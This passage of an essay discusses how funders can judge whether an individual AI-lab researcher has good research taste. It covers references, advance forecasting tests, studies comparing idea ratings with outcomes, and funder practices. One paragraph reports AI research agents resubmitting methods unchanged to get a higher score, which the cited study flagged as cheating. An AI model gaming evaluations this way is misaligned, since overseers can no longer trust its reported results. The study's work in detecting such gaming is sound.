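Suppose the colleague is honest and right 80% of the time, and otherwise names one of the wrong people at random. The estimate for X then rises to 38%. But if the colleague likes X and there is a 50% chance that they would have named X whatever happened, it rises only to 27%:

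| What the funder has | Chance that X made the decision | Estimate that X has good taste |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 20% | 25% |
| Reference from a colleague who may just be helping X | 30% | 27% |
| Reference from an honest colleague | 80% | 38% |
| Certainty that X made the decision | 100% | 43% |

The honest colleague is wrong one time in five but still gives the funder most of the benefit that certainty would. The friendly colleague knows just as much, but the funder learns very little because it can't tell which answers are honest. So a funder should probably worry more about referees' motives than about how accurately they remember.

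One solution is for the funder to ask about the project without revealing which team member has applied, so the referee can't deliberately favour the applicant. But applicants usually choose their own referees and tell them about the application. If the funder asks other team members instead, they may guess that somebody is planning to leave, which could harm the applicant.

A manager who wants to keep a researcher has a reason to withhold praise, and can do so without lying by sending a short, dull letter or not replying at all. Company rules may also prevent a manager from discussing unpublished work, or from confirming anything beyond the researcher's job title and dates of employment. A funder who treats silence as a bad sign would therefore penalise some of the people whose managers value them most.

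Physicists rely heavily on letters, but neither ECFA nor Boumediene and colleagues tested how well letters predict later research. A funder could test this by keeping the letters it receives and comparing them with the applicants' results five or ten years later. It would have to follow the applicants it rejected as well as those it funded, because if nearly everyone it funded had excellent letters, their results alone would show little about whether excellent letters matter.

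### What a funder could ask an AI lab for

AI labs probably have rough equivalents of most of the physicists' methods, but they have less reason to share them with a funder who wants to hire away their staff. The table suggests what a funder could reasonably request:

| In particle physics | Likely equivalent at an AI lab | What a funder could request |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis notes | Project proposals, experiment logs and code history | A private look at one document, with the lab's permission |
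| Convenorships | Leading a team or project | Who chose the person, and what they could decide alone |
| Selection for conference talks | Presenting a result inside or outside the lab | Whether the speaker led the work or just presents well |
| Database of contributions | Performance reviews and promotion cases | A short factual statement from the lab about the person's role |
| Reference letters | References from managers and colleagues | Separate answers from several people, including some who have left |

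The documents in the first row might be the most useful, because people usually write a proposal before they know whether the project will work. They are also likely to be the most confidential. Physics collaborations hesitate to publish their notes even though public money pays for much of their research, and companies also have commercial secrets to protect.

Referees in physics may also find it easier to be generous. A physicist who takes a job at another university can often stay in the same collaboration, so the referee may not lose a colleague. At an AI lab, a manager who helps X get an outside grant will probably have to replace X. Former employees don't have that problem and may be more candid, though they could be X's friends or rivals, and the lab's confidentiality rules may still bind them.

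AI labs have an advantage here because their research teams are usually much smaller than the big physics collaborations. On a team of 24, like the one behind "Towards Monosemanticity", several people may have watched a decision being made. Funders should therefore not exclude co-authors as referees, since they are most likely to know who made it.

Boumediene and colleagues also mention a form of assessment, then growing in popularity, in which applicants choose five papers and describe their contributions to each. They note that it works properly only with an interview. A funder could also ask referees about those specific claims. "X proposed the second experiment, and the rest of us thought it was a waste of time" is easier to check with another colleague than "X is brilliant".

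Referees can often say who did what without revealing anything confidential. A member of the deception detector team could tell a funder that the junior member had found the flaw in the data, without explaining how the detector worked. The funder couldn't check whether the flaw was real, but it could check who found it first by asking another team member.

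## Testing judgment before the result is known

Evaluators who use references, author lists or job moves start from a result and work back to the person whose judgment produced it. The alternative is to record a researcher's choices or predictions in advance and score them when the results come in. Each record has a name and date, so nobody has to remember who decided what.

Some researchers keep such records for themselves. In *My research logfile*, Nicholas Carlini looks back at his dated notes of ideas for papers on adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks on AI systems. The published list stops at 2019 so that he could judge the ideas with some hindsight. He had pursued only about one in five of the ideas he thought worth writing down, so the log also includes rejected ideas, which a publication record leaves out. But researchers whose old ideas now look foolish are presumably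 less likely to publish their logs.

### From exercises to a test

Researchers find out slowly whether they chose a good problem, so Chris Olah's rough note *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) offers quicker ways to get feedback. In one exercise, a researcher lists ideas, a mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss their disagreements. In another, the researcher compares their expectations for one of their own ideas with the results when someone else tries it. Someone who brainstorms a lot may have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, so other people's experiments can provide far more feedback than their own.

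Olah meant these exercises for learning, and warns that the feedback is worse than trying the idea. As evidence for a funder they have two further weaknesses. A mentor's rating is only another opinion, and people may misremember what they expected once they know the result. A few changes would turn the exercises into a test:

1. Researchers write short proposals of the same length, each with an agreed measure of success, and an organiser removes the names.
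2. Everyone taking the test privately ranks the proposals or forecasts how they will do. The organiser stores the answers with a date.
3. The organiser runs all the proposals, or a random selection of them.
4. People who have not seen the forecasts carry out the projects.
5. Reviewers who have not seen them either score the results.

The fourth step matters because a team lead who predicts a project will succeed and then runs it can make the prediction come true by working harder.

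### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose the organiser puts the proposals in pairs, and each forecaster gives a probability p that the first of the pair will get the better result. The forecaster's penalty for that pair is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the first proposal did better and 0 if the second did. This is the Brier score, a common way of scoring forecasts. Here are four invented forecasts by researcher X:

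| Pair | X's probability for the first | Which did better | Did X favour it? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | First | Yes | 0.04 |
| 2 | 60% | Second | No | 0.36 |
| 3 | 30% | Second | Yes | 0.09 |
| 4 | 90% | First | Yes | 0.01 |

X favoured the right proposal three times out of four, with an average penalty of 0.125. Someone who answered 50% every time would average 0.25. The rule also discourages false confidence. If X believes the first proposal has a 60% chance, answering 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.24, while answering 90% raises it to 0.33.

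Four pairs are far too few to learn much about X. A funder would need about 150 pairs to have an 80% chance of recognising someone who picks the better proposal 60% of the time, with a 5% chance of mistaking a guesser for such a judge. That means 300 proposals if each appears only once. If the judge instead ranks all the proposals in a single list, about 70 are enough on standard assumptions, because each result counts in many comparisons. For a judge who is right 70% of the time, about 37 separate pairs would be enough.

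Bad luck in execution makes the test harder. If it reverses the result of one pair in five, someone who picks the better idea 60% of the time picks the one with the better result only 56% of the time. The funder would then need about 430 pairs.

### Ratings before and after execution

These tests can work only if the original idea affects how the finished project turns out. Kornish and Ulrich (2014) examined this for household products in *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation*. They contrasted the proverb that you can't make a silk purse out of a sow's ear with the "Midas hypothesis" that an innovator with the right resources can create value out of almost anything. If the Midas hypothesis were true of research, a funder should care much more about execution than about choice of problem.

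Kornish and Ulrich compared judgments of the original ideas with sales at Quirky, a company that developed products from its members' ideas. The sample covered 160 products, according to the American Marketing Association's *Does the Original Product Idea Always Mean Go-To Market Success?* *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter* (2017), also from the association, summarises their finding on the raw idea's importance as "Very important!"

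Quirky had already picked these products from weekly contests with more than 100 entries, so the relationship might be even stronger among unselected ideas. But people who judge a kitchen gadget are also potential buyers, so their opinions partly measure demand for it. A researcher's opinion of an experiment is less direct evidence of its result.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, ran something much closer to the test described above. They randomly assigned research ideas about language models to 43 researchers, within topics each researcher had chosen. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers had three months to carry out their idea and write a short paper, and could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas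 came from then scored the papers. Other reviewers had already scored the same ideas before anyone tried them. These are the average scores out of 10, with the correlation between each idea's scores before and after:

| | Human ideas: before | After | Correlation | AI ideas: before | After | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | −0.08 | 5.8 | 4.7 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.21 | 5.7 | 3.9 | −0.32 |
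| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.02 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.16 | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas lost their lead once people tried them. For a funder, though, the correlations matter more than the averages, because an average can stay the same even if reviewers rank the ideas in entirely the wrong order. The average scores for human ideas hardly changed except on overall quality, but the first reviewers' ranking was almost useless for predicting how the ideas would score after they were tried.

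The reviewers' comments suggest one reason. Before execution, reviewers often wrote as though the method would work, and said it would make a good paper if it did. After execution, almost all reviewers considered whether it had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the earlier reviewers had mostly overlooked.

This is weaker evidence against human judgment than it looks. With only 19 human ideas, the true correlation for overall quality could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Only one person carried out each idea, so differences in skill between those people also added noise to the results. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, chosen because someone could try them in three months.

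The study also allows a rough estimate of the cost of an advance test. The executors spent an average of 103 hours each and earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. At those rates, 70 projects would cost about $190,000, not counting computing and reviews. Any number of people can rank the same 70 projects, so testing 50 people would cost less than $4,000 per person.

### Forecasting which idea works better

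It takes less work to test judgment on experiments that other people have already done. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas from AI conference papers and asked which of the two had won on more benchmarks. They recruited 25 experts, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs. The experts spent about nine minutes on each judgment, and their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, about the same as guessing.

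Wen and colleagues also picked out the most accurate expert on each topic. Together, those five were right 60% of the time. This doesn't show that some experts have better taste than others, because there were only nine pairs per topic on average. If all 25 experts had guessed at random, the best of the five on each topic would have been right about 69% of the time. A funder who gives many applicants a short test and picks the top scorer could also mistake luck for taste.

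Wen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, and it did much better. With a system for finding relevant papers, it was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while GPT-4.1 without this training did little better than guessing. This is good evidence that the outcomes of AI experiments are partly predictable, which they must be for any test of judgment in advance to work.

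The evidence that the model beats people is weaker. It was right on 29 of the 45 pairs the experts judged (64.4%), only seven more than the experts' majority vote. It was also right on 21 of 33 comparisons between existing methods and unpublished ideas, mostly new prompting techniques. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to smaller models, using results from public leaderboards.

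Old experiments are useful for testing judgment only if the person or model taking the test does not know the results. *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?*, by roytburg and Shi, had models propose ablations (experiments that remove part of a method to see whether it matters) for safety papers. In July 2026, a reader who liked the approach questioned the results because a figure listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper that came out two months after the model's release. People can know the answers too. Wen and colleagues threw out three expert judgments because the experts had already read about both ideas, and researchers at AI labs often hear about results long before publication.

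### Agreement among safety researchers

Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* tested judgment about AI safety proposals without running any experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. Four researchers rated each proposal, first alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, two researchers choosing between the same two proposals agreed only 53% of the time. After discussion, the preferences they held with strong confidence matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher had a clear, confident preference. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Fable 5, the best of the AI models they tested.

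The reasons researchers disagreed are useful for designing a test. In 17% of cases, one researcher had simply misread the proposal, which has little to do with taste. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and an experiment could show who was right. In 21%, they weighted or combined criteria such as importance and novelty differently, which no experiment would settle.

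Nobody carried out the proposals, so a high score on this benchmark means agreeing with experienced researchers, who could all be wrong. Given the near-zero correlations that Si and colleagues found, a funder should be reluctant to treat agreement as a substitute for results.

### A common test for 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared ideas from people and AI systems for reducing the same failures, such as deception or giving in to a user's false beliefs. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each of whom had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea for a particular failure. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and trained the same small model for every idea about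 a given failure.

They scored each idea on several benchmarks. On each one, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closed:

(score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

A method that takes the model from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that closes half of the gap on two of them but none of it on a third gets zero. A method also gets zero if it clearly damages the model's general abilities.

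The AI systems, built on Claude Opus 4.8, spent up to 48 hours proposing methods, training the model, reading the scores and trying again. Their best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The best AI method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random errors in their scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would score about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading labs might have had more time, more resources and stronger incentives to develop better ideas.

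For deception, the best human idea and the best AI idea had the same central mechanism. Both trained the model, when pressured to lie, to give the same honest answer it gives in a neutral setting. Much of the difference in their scores may therefore have come from later refinements, which only the AI systems could test.

Despite these problems, the set-up avoids much of the difficulty of attribution, because each idea comes from a known person whose colleagues, computers and engineering skill have little effect on the score. But with only about one idea per person, the results can show which approaches worked but are almost no use for judging which of the 28 researchers has the best taste.

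### Slow problems and unpopular ideas

Tests need results within a reasonable time, so they favour problems that can be worked on quickly. Each method in Chen and colleagues' study had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A researcher who is good at choosing problems that take five years might do no better than average on such a test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that some important alignment tasks are so hard to supervise that people may not notice serious errors in the finished work. For those tasks, even waiting five years would not produce a reliable score.

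A funder can partly avoid this by asking researchers to forecast the early steps of a long project, such as whether a deception detector will still work on a larger model, or which of two explanations the first experiment will support. Researchers could also forecast the results of long projects that other people are going to run anyway, which takes little effort, but those forecasts take years to score. Neither kind of forecast tests whether somebody can recognise that a project is worth five years of work.

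Another objection is that the best ideas often look bad to most people. Christian Szegedy, an AI researcher whose advice Olah includes in his note, said most of his errors came from listening to his mentors' criticism, and most of his best work was on things others had called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since we hear less from people whose mentors were right.

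This is a good reason not to score people by how well they agree with a mentor or a panel. It is a weaker objection to scoring them by results, if the organiser also runs the unpopular proposals. Suppose X disagrees with the majority on 20 separate pairs and is right about 14 of them. Someone guessing would do at least that well only about 6% of the time, so X's unusual opinions deserve some attention.

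Counting correct pairs can still be unfair to someone who looks for rare, very large successes, because an idea with a one-in-ten chance of changing the field will lose most of its comparisons. The organiser could instead ask how likely each proposal is to end up among the best 5%, but would need many more proposals to score those answers, because only one in 20 would qualify.

### Gaming the score

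People can make proposals look better without improving them. Kornish and Jones (2021), in *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, found that people rate ideas more highly when their descriptions are longer. Wen and colleagues found that complicated mathematics often misled their experts into favouring ideas that did not work. Requiring a fixed length and format would help with the bias towards longer descriptions. Running the experiments addresses both problems, since neither extra words nor extra equations improve a benchmark result.

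Results can be gamed too. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the AI systems' 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of these were methods the systems had resubmitted unchanged for another chance at a higher score. A researcher could similarly take several tests and show a funder only the best result. To prevent this, the organiser should register everyone who starts a test and report all of their scores.

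The Brier score rewards honest probabilities only if each forecaster wants the lowest expected penalty. If only the best scorer out of 100 gets a grant, an applicant may do better by making extreme forecasts and hoping to get lucky. Funders can reduce this temptation by treating the score as one piece of evidence instead of automatically funding the best scorer.

### Choosing ideas and having them

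A person may be good at choosing the better of two proposals but bad at thinking of good ones, or the reverse. Person-based grants require both abilities, because the researcher has to come up with the options before choosing among them.

The same test can measure how well people judge others' proposals and how well their own proposals turn out. Each participant could submit several proposals under a code known only to the organiser, then rank everyone else's. The organiser would score the rankings against the results and separately compare how well each person's own proposals did. The second score would take longer to become reliable because it is based on fewer proposals. If 20 people submit four proposals each, each person ranks 76 proposals but has only four of their own to be scored.

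To test judgment about later decisions in a project, the organiser could take a finished but unpublished project, show participants the plots from its third week, and ask whether to continue, what to try next and which odd result to follow up. The project's later results would help to score the answers about what to try next. But if the team gave up in the fourth week, somebody would have to restart the project to find out whether stopping was right.

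## What a funder can learn about a researcher from a large AI lab

AI labs pay their own researchers, so outside funders seldom have to judge these researchers until they want to do something else. A researcher may quit and apply for a grant. *Career development and transition funding*, a page from Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, lists a former senior machine learning engineer at an AI company as someone it might fund, though for six months of study rather than research. A researcher may also found a new group. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving and similar funders get no promising applications for most of the work they want done. Training programmes also need mentors, some of whom still work at labs. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* lists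 several such programmes it has funded, including MATS, which teaches research in Berkeley.

These roles require different kinds of judgment. Someone with a personal grant makes nearly all the choices in a project, and a founder also has to choose people. A mentor mostly picks problems that other people will work on for a few months, so a mistake matters less.

### What person-based funders ask about joint work

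The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds biomedical scientists in the US under the slogan "People, not projects". Stern (2019) explains in *How HHMI Evaluates Science* that scientists choose their five most significant papers and write a short statement about the impact of each. The number of papers, the journals they appeared in and the scientist's other research funding don't count.

HHMI also uses a "deletion test" to judge an applicant's counterfactual contribution over a whole career. The facilitator of UC Davis' *HHMI Application Strategy Workshop* (2026), where HHMI-funded scientists advised applicants, said the test is whether someone else would answer the same questions on a similar timeline if the applicant did not exist.

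For a researcher from an AI lab, the test doesn't distinguish good judgment from a lack of competitors. Trenton Bricken argued for sparse autoencoders at Anthropic while at least two outside teams were working on the same idea, so that choice might fail the test even if it was excellent. A researcher who works on a problem that everyone else has avoided for good reason would pass easily.

Applicants can also practise their answers. Siobhan Brady, a plant biologist who became an HHMI Investigator in 2024, told the workshop that she tried out her case for passing the deletion test on colleagues and rewrote the parts that didn't convince them. This is fair, but reviewers then see the best available argument for the applicant's importance and have to judge its accuracy themselves. Another panellist, Neil Hunter, who has reviewed for HHMI's early-career programme, said that review panels are impressed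 when junior scientists already collaborate with leading people in their field. That could bring back some of the Matthew effect that HHMI tries to reduce by ignoring journal names.

Few lab researchers could apply to HHMI's main programme, because it requires at least seven years since a first independent faculty position. The European Research Council (ERC), by contrast, accepts applicants whatever their current employer, according to its *Webinar on ERC Work Programme 2026*, though they need an institution to host the grant.

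Under the European Research Council's *ERC Work Programme 2027* (2026), applicants list up to ten research outputs and may explain their role in each. Applicants for the early-career Starting Grant should also show potential for independence, for example with an important paper as main author or any paper without their PhD supervisor. Almost any paper from an AI lab would qualify under the second option, even one with 24 authors, because the supervisor usually works elsewhere. The rule makes sense for people who have just left a supervisor's lab, but it doesn't show whether an applicant can work independently of a later boss.

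Since the 2024 calls, ERC panels have primarily evaluated the project rather than the applicant (European Research Council, 2025). But the newer ERC Plus Grant, worth up to €7 million over up to seven years, gives past achievements more weight than the regular grants do.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, often asks for a narrative CV, in which applicants describe their contributions in prose. UKRI's *Résumé for Research and Innovation (R4RI)* suggests mentioning expertise that was "critical to the team's success" or leadership in shaping a team's direction. But a team submits a single CV for all its members, and the word limit is the same whatever the team's size. The University of Glasgow's *A Short Guide to Team Narrative CVs* therefore tells larger teams to accept that some individual achievements won't fit. That is reasonable when the whole team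 will receive the money, but less helpful to a later funder who wants to know about one member.

Some fellowship panels ask more directly about individual contributions. Whitlock (2024), in *Notes on selection criteria from an HFSP review committee panelist*, lists questions such as whether a candidate set up a new technology in their PhD lab and what they did single-handedly. A researcher in an AI lab may have excellent judgment and still have done nothing single-handedly.

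Funders that support alignment researchers tend to use shorter applications. For its career transition grants, Coefficient Giving asks for a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a two-page CV, a budget and any academic transcripts. None of these is specifically about joint work, although the form has a few more questions and Coefficient Giving may interview applicants. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, listed "strategic judgment" as a criterion alongside track record. This meant making well-thought-out decisions under uncertainty, which is close to research taste. The criteria don't include a way to tell an applicant's decisions from those of their colleagues.

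The Long-Term Future Fund was one of the first grantmakers to give small grants to individuals, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. Individual fund managers decide whether to calculate an estimate of a grant's impact, according to a reply from the fund in the discussion of *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*.

Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 programme takes no applications. Its *Fellows Community* says that early-career fellows, who receive money for a three-year project, are chosen through a closed nomination process. A nominator may know exactly who made the key decisions on a joint paper. But a junior lab employee whom no nominator has noticed can't submit any evidence, however good it is.

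### Whether these questions improve selection

Funders publish far more about how they choose people than about how well their methods work. Stern suggests that universities copy parts of HHMI's process for promotion and tenure, but his slides don't compare the scientists HHMI selects with those another process would have selected. UKRI invites applicants and assessors to comment on its CV format in a survey, which can show whether people like the format but not whether it identifies better researchers.

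Later success is hard to interpret too. HHMI says more than 30 of its current or former investigators have won Nobel Prizes. But it appoints scientists who are already established, then pays their salaries and research costs for renewable seven-year terms. The prizes could be due to HHMI's selection, its money, or the reputations the scientists had before they applied.

The variety of narrative CVs could allow a better test. The Joint Funders Group's *Shared Evaluation Framework* (2023) notes that the group's members use several versions. Funders could randomly assign applicants a version with or without a compulsory question about key decisions, then compare the later research of the people each version favoured. They would also need to follow the rejected applicants.

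Some people with experience of alignment grantmaking doubt that a better form would help much. They think the most ambitious proposals are so hard to understand that only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate them. Those people also have strong opinions and want their own research directions funded. But leading interpretability researchers could reportedly assess far more proposals than they receive, so the shortage of evaluators may be partly because funders don't ask them.

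The shortage is worse for applicants from labs, because many of the people qualified to judge their work are probably their colleagues or competitors. But a funder that can't judge whether an approach was promising can still ask the applicant's colleagues to say who proposed it and who wanted to drop it.

### What outsiders can't see in a lab record

Outsiders rarely hear about failed projects at any institution, but AI labs also have reasons not to publish successful ones. A published result might help competitors, reveal how an unreleased model works, or make a model easier to misuse. So a lab researcher can do good work for several years and have little of it public.

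Suppose X makes the key decision on five projects, and the lab publishes half of its successes and none of its failures. With the invented chances of success used earlier (30% with good taste, 10% without), someone with good taste would have a 44% chance of having no published successes. A funder who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that X has good taste should lower that estimate only to about 13% if X has no published successes. If the lab published every success, the estimate should fall to 7%.

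Computing power has the opposite effect and can make a record look better than the judgment behind it. Suppose the lab has enough to try ten approaches, each with the same chances as before and independent of the others. At least one will work 97% of the time for someone with good taste, and 65% of the time for someone without it. One success therefore raises the probability that X has good taste from 20% to only 27%, instead of 43%. If X later has a grant that pays for one approach at a time, the difference between good and ordinary judgment will matter much more than it did at the lab.

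Engineering support has a similar effect. If other people keep the training runs going and fix the bugs, X may never learn which of their own ideas would be too much trouble for a small group. Judging that is also part of taste, and lab papers don't show whether X can do it.

Managers often set the priorities, too. X may have spent three years making good decisions about a problem somebody else chose, or may have proposed a better problem and lost the argument. The published record would be the same in either case. Managers can also end a project for business reasons, so an abandoned project isn't always evidence about the researcher who wanted to continue it.

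A funder can't correct for all this by raising or lowering every lab researcher's score, because one applicant may have worked under heavy secrecy, which hides good work, and with a lot of computing power, which makes ordinary work look better. But the applicant can usually describe those conditions without giving away secrets. For example, saying "We tried about a dozen approaches and I picked two of them" doesn't reveal what the approaches were.

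### When AI agents do part of the research

Somebody reading an AI paper from late 2026 has to consider that a decision in it may have come from an AI model rather than from one of the people who worked on it. This possibility hardly arose for papers from 2024. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This is the company's own measure, it used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Even if the figure is much too high, readers have to consider the possibility.

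The agents' judgment looks weaker in outside tests. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two case studies are too few to establish how good the agents are, especially as newer models have since come out. But they suggest that building experiments has become weaker evidence about a person, and that researchers still had to decide whether to believe the results.

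If an agent proposes twenty experiments and X picks the one that matters, X has shown some taste, just as if X had picked the best of a colleague's ideas. X has shown much less by letting the agent run all twenty and writing up whatever works. A contribution statement might describe both cases as "designed the experiments".

AI agents could make attribution easier inside a lab. People usually give agents written instructions, which a system can store with a name and a date, whereas two people who settle on an approach over lunch leave no record. An applicant could show that they told the agent to stop using the early data before anyone else had mentioned the problem. A funder would need the lab's permission to see these logs, and they would not include what colleagues said to the applicant just before the applicant typed the instruction.

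Agents may also make it easier for researchers to leave a lab. Someone who depended on three engineers might now manage with agents and a decent computing budget. That would reduce one of the differences between working at a lab and working on a grant, though it wouldn't replace a colleague who was good at spotting bad ideas.

### Prediction or attribution

One response is that a funder doesn't need to solve these problems, because it needs to predict who will do good work next. A researcher who has repeatedly been close to good work is a good bet, whoever deserves the credit. The opposing view is that such predictions fail when researchers leave the team that produced their record.

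Funders' rules involve both prediction and attribution. According to *Our grantmaking process*, the ARM Fund, which makes grants for AI safety, favours applicants with a record of valuable work but is very open to people who are new to the field. That rule is mostly about prediction, while HHMI's deletion test is closer to attribution. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving accepted track records in general, but for unrestricted grants to organisations it expected future plans to align closely with the organisation's earlier successes. Otherwise it recommended applying for a project grant. Coefficient Giving seems to accept that a record predicts less well when the work changes.

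Suppose a researcher called Ruth wants to leave a lab after four years and hire two people to study deception in AI models. Her evidence could look like this:

| Kind of evidence | Reason to fund her | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Author lists | Five successful papers in four years | She was never first author, and all five came from one lab |
| Contribution statements | One credits her and a colleague with proposing the main experiment | The other four list only tasks |
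| Results in several teams | Projects did well under two different leads | The computers, models and engineers were the same each time |
| A departure | The team's next paper did well after the first lead left | That lead had already chosen the problem |
| References | A former colleague says she stopped a project that was going nowhere | Her manager will confirm only her job title |
| Advance test | She picked the better of two proposals 33 times out of 50 | Other people wrote the proposals, and all were short projects |

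Someone who cares only about prediction could reasonably fund Ruth on this record. Good work kept happening around her under two leads, and someone guessing would do as well as she did on the advance test only about 2% of the time. But much of the evidence would look the same if the lab were responsible. The former colleague's story and the advance test are the most useful evidence because they concern Ruth's own choices and would still be relevant after she left the lab.

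Suppose the funder thinks two explanations of Ruth's record are equally likely. Either her judgment produced it, or the leads' judgment did and she was a capable colleague. If she stays at the lab, her next project has a 30% chance of success either way. On a grant of her own, the chance is 30% if the judgment was hers and 10% if it was the leads', for an average of 20%.

The prediction argument holds up under this test better than we might expect. With the same invented numbers, an applicant the funder knows nothing about has a 14% chance of success. Ruth is more likely to succeed than that applicant, even though the funder can't say who made the decisions.

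Attribution becomes valuable when the applicants' chances of success are closer. Suppose another applicant has one success that the funder can trace to them, which gives their next project a chance of about 19%. Without more information, the funder would choose Ruth, whose chance is 20%. It then asks one of her former colleagues who made the key decisions, and the colleague is honest and right 80% of the time. If the colleague names Ruth, her chance rises to 26% and the funder backs her. If the colleague names a lead, her chance falls to 14% and the funder backs the other applicant. On average, asking raises the chosen project's chance of success from 20% to 22.5%, a modest gain that takes one phone call.

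So the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. A funder needs to predict what a researcher will do in new surroundings, and attribution is one of the main ways to do that. But even perfect attribution can mislead if Ruth made every key decision after her colleague Tom had talked her out of her worse ideas. The funder should also ask who she argued with, and whether Tom would be available to discuss her ideas for an hour a week.

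### Choosing what to fund

Funding the whole team avoids much of the difficulty because the people who produced the record stay together. The ERC's Synergy Grant does something like this for two to four lead researchers working on a problem that none of them could tackle alone. It pays up to €10 million over six years, sometimes with extra funding, and applicants have to describe what each of them will contribute. For a lab team, a funder could pay for the two or three people who made decisions together and leave most of the 24 authors where they are.

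Keeping more people together is expensive, though, and they would still lose access to the lab's computers and unreleased models. If keeping a team of five intact raises the chance of success from Ruth's 20% to 30%, the team is worth at most one and a half times her grant. Her plan needs three salaries, so paying five would cost slightly too much. The team would be worth the money if it could also try harder problems. The funder also can't assume that all five want to leave.

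A small first grant is cheaper and lets Ruth make the decisions. Coefficient Giving typically preferred to start new grantees in its governance programme with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and to consider renewal once it had more evidence. This suits lab researchers because the main uncertainty is how they will do outside the lab.

However, the funder would learn less from the result of one project than it might hope. If it starts out 50% confident that Ruth has good judgment, a success raises that to 75%, but a failure lowers it only to 44%. A funder that renewed only the successful grants would drop 70% of the people with good judgment after their first project. The funder would do better to look at Ruth's decisions. She could keep a short dated log of which options she considered, what she expected to happen and why she changed direction, so that nobody would have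 to reconstruct this later. Few other people could have made these choices for her.

Short grants can also make Ruth look less ambitious than she is. If she needs a result within a year to get more money, she will probably choose a problem that produces one, and many important alignment problems take longer. The funder could promise at the start that a well-reasoned decision to abandon the project won't count against renewal, and keep that promise.

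Before making even a small grant, a funder can ask for a decision history. The applicant picks two projects, including one that failed or the team abandoned, and describes two or three choices in each. For each choice, they list the alternatives and explain which one they wanted at the time, who disagreed and what happened. The funder then puts the same questions to two colleagues who haven't read the applicant's account. This takes more time than the ERC's optional note about each output, but it is much harder to rehearse because the colleagues may remember the losing side of the argument.

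A decision history has the same weaknesses as any reference, but a funder can still learn from two accounts that differ. If Ruth says she stopped the project and a colleague says that three of them stopped it together, the funder has learned that the decision was partly hers, and perhaps that she overstates her role.

When a researcher has almost no record, a funder can support a specific project instead of the person. Coefficient Giving's governance call, for example, would consider people without a research record if their project was promising and had a particularly clear scope. But this helps only if someone can tell which projects are good. Si and colleagues found that reviewers' scores for research ideas hardly predicted the finished projects' scores, and very ambitious alignment proposals are presumably even harder to judge. A project grant also gives the researcher less freedom to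 drop a bad idea, and the decision to drop one is part of what a funder of people is paying for.

Project funding therefore works best for problems with a quick, clear check, such as finding a flaw that someone has planted in a model. For a researcher like Ruth, who is leaving alone to work on something slower, a funder would usually do better to review a decision history and then offer a grant of about two years. That is long enough for her to make some real choices, and the funder can afford the loss if it turns out to be wrong about her. If the history shows that she and Tom made the important decisions together, the funder should offer to fund both.

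A mentor still working at a lab needs less checking. A fellowship programme can give a new mentor one or two fellows, record the problems the mentor suggests, and see after a few rounds how the projects turned out. The fellows' skill will affect the results, so the programme should also ask them which of the mentor's suggestions they were glad to have ignored.
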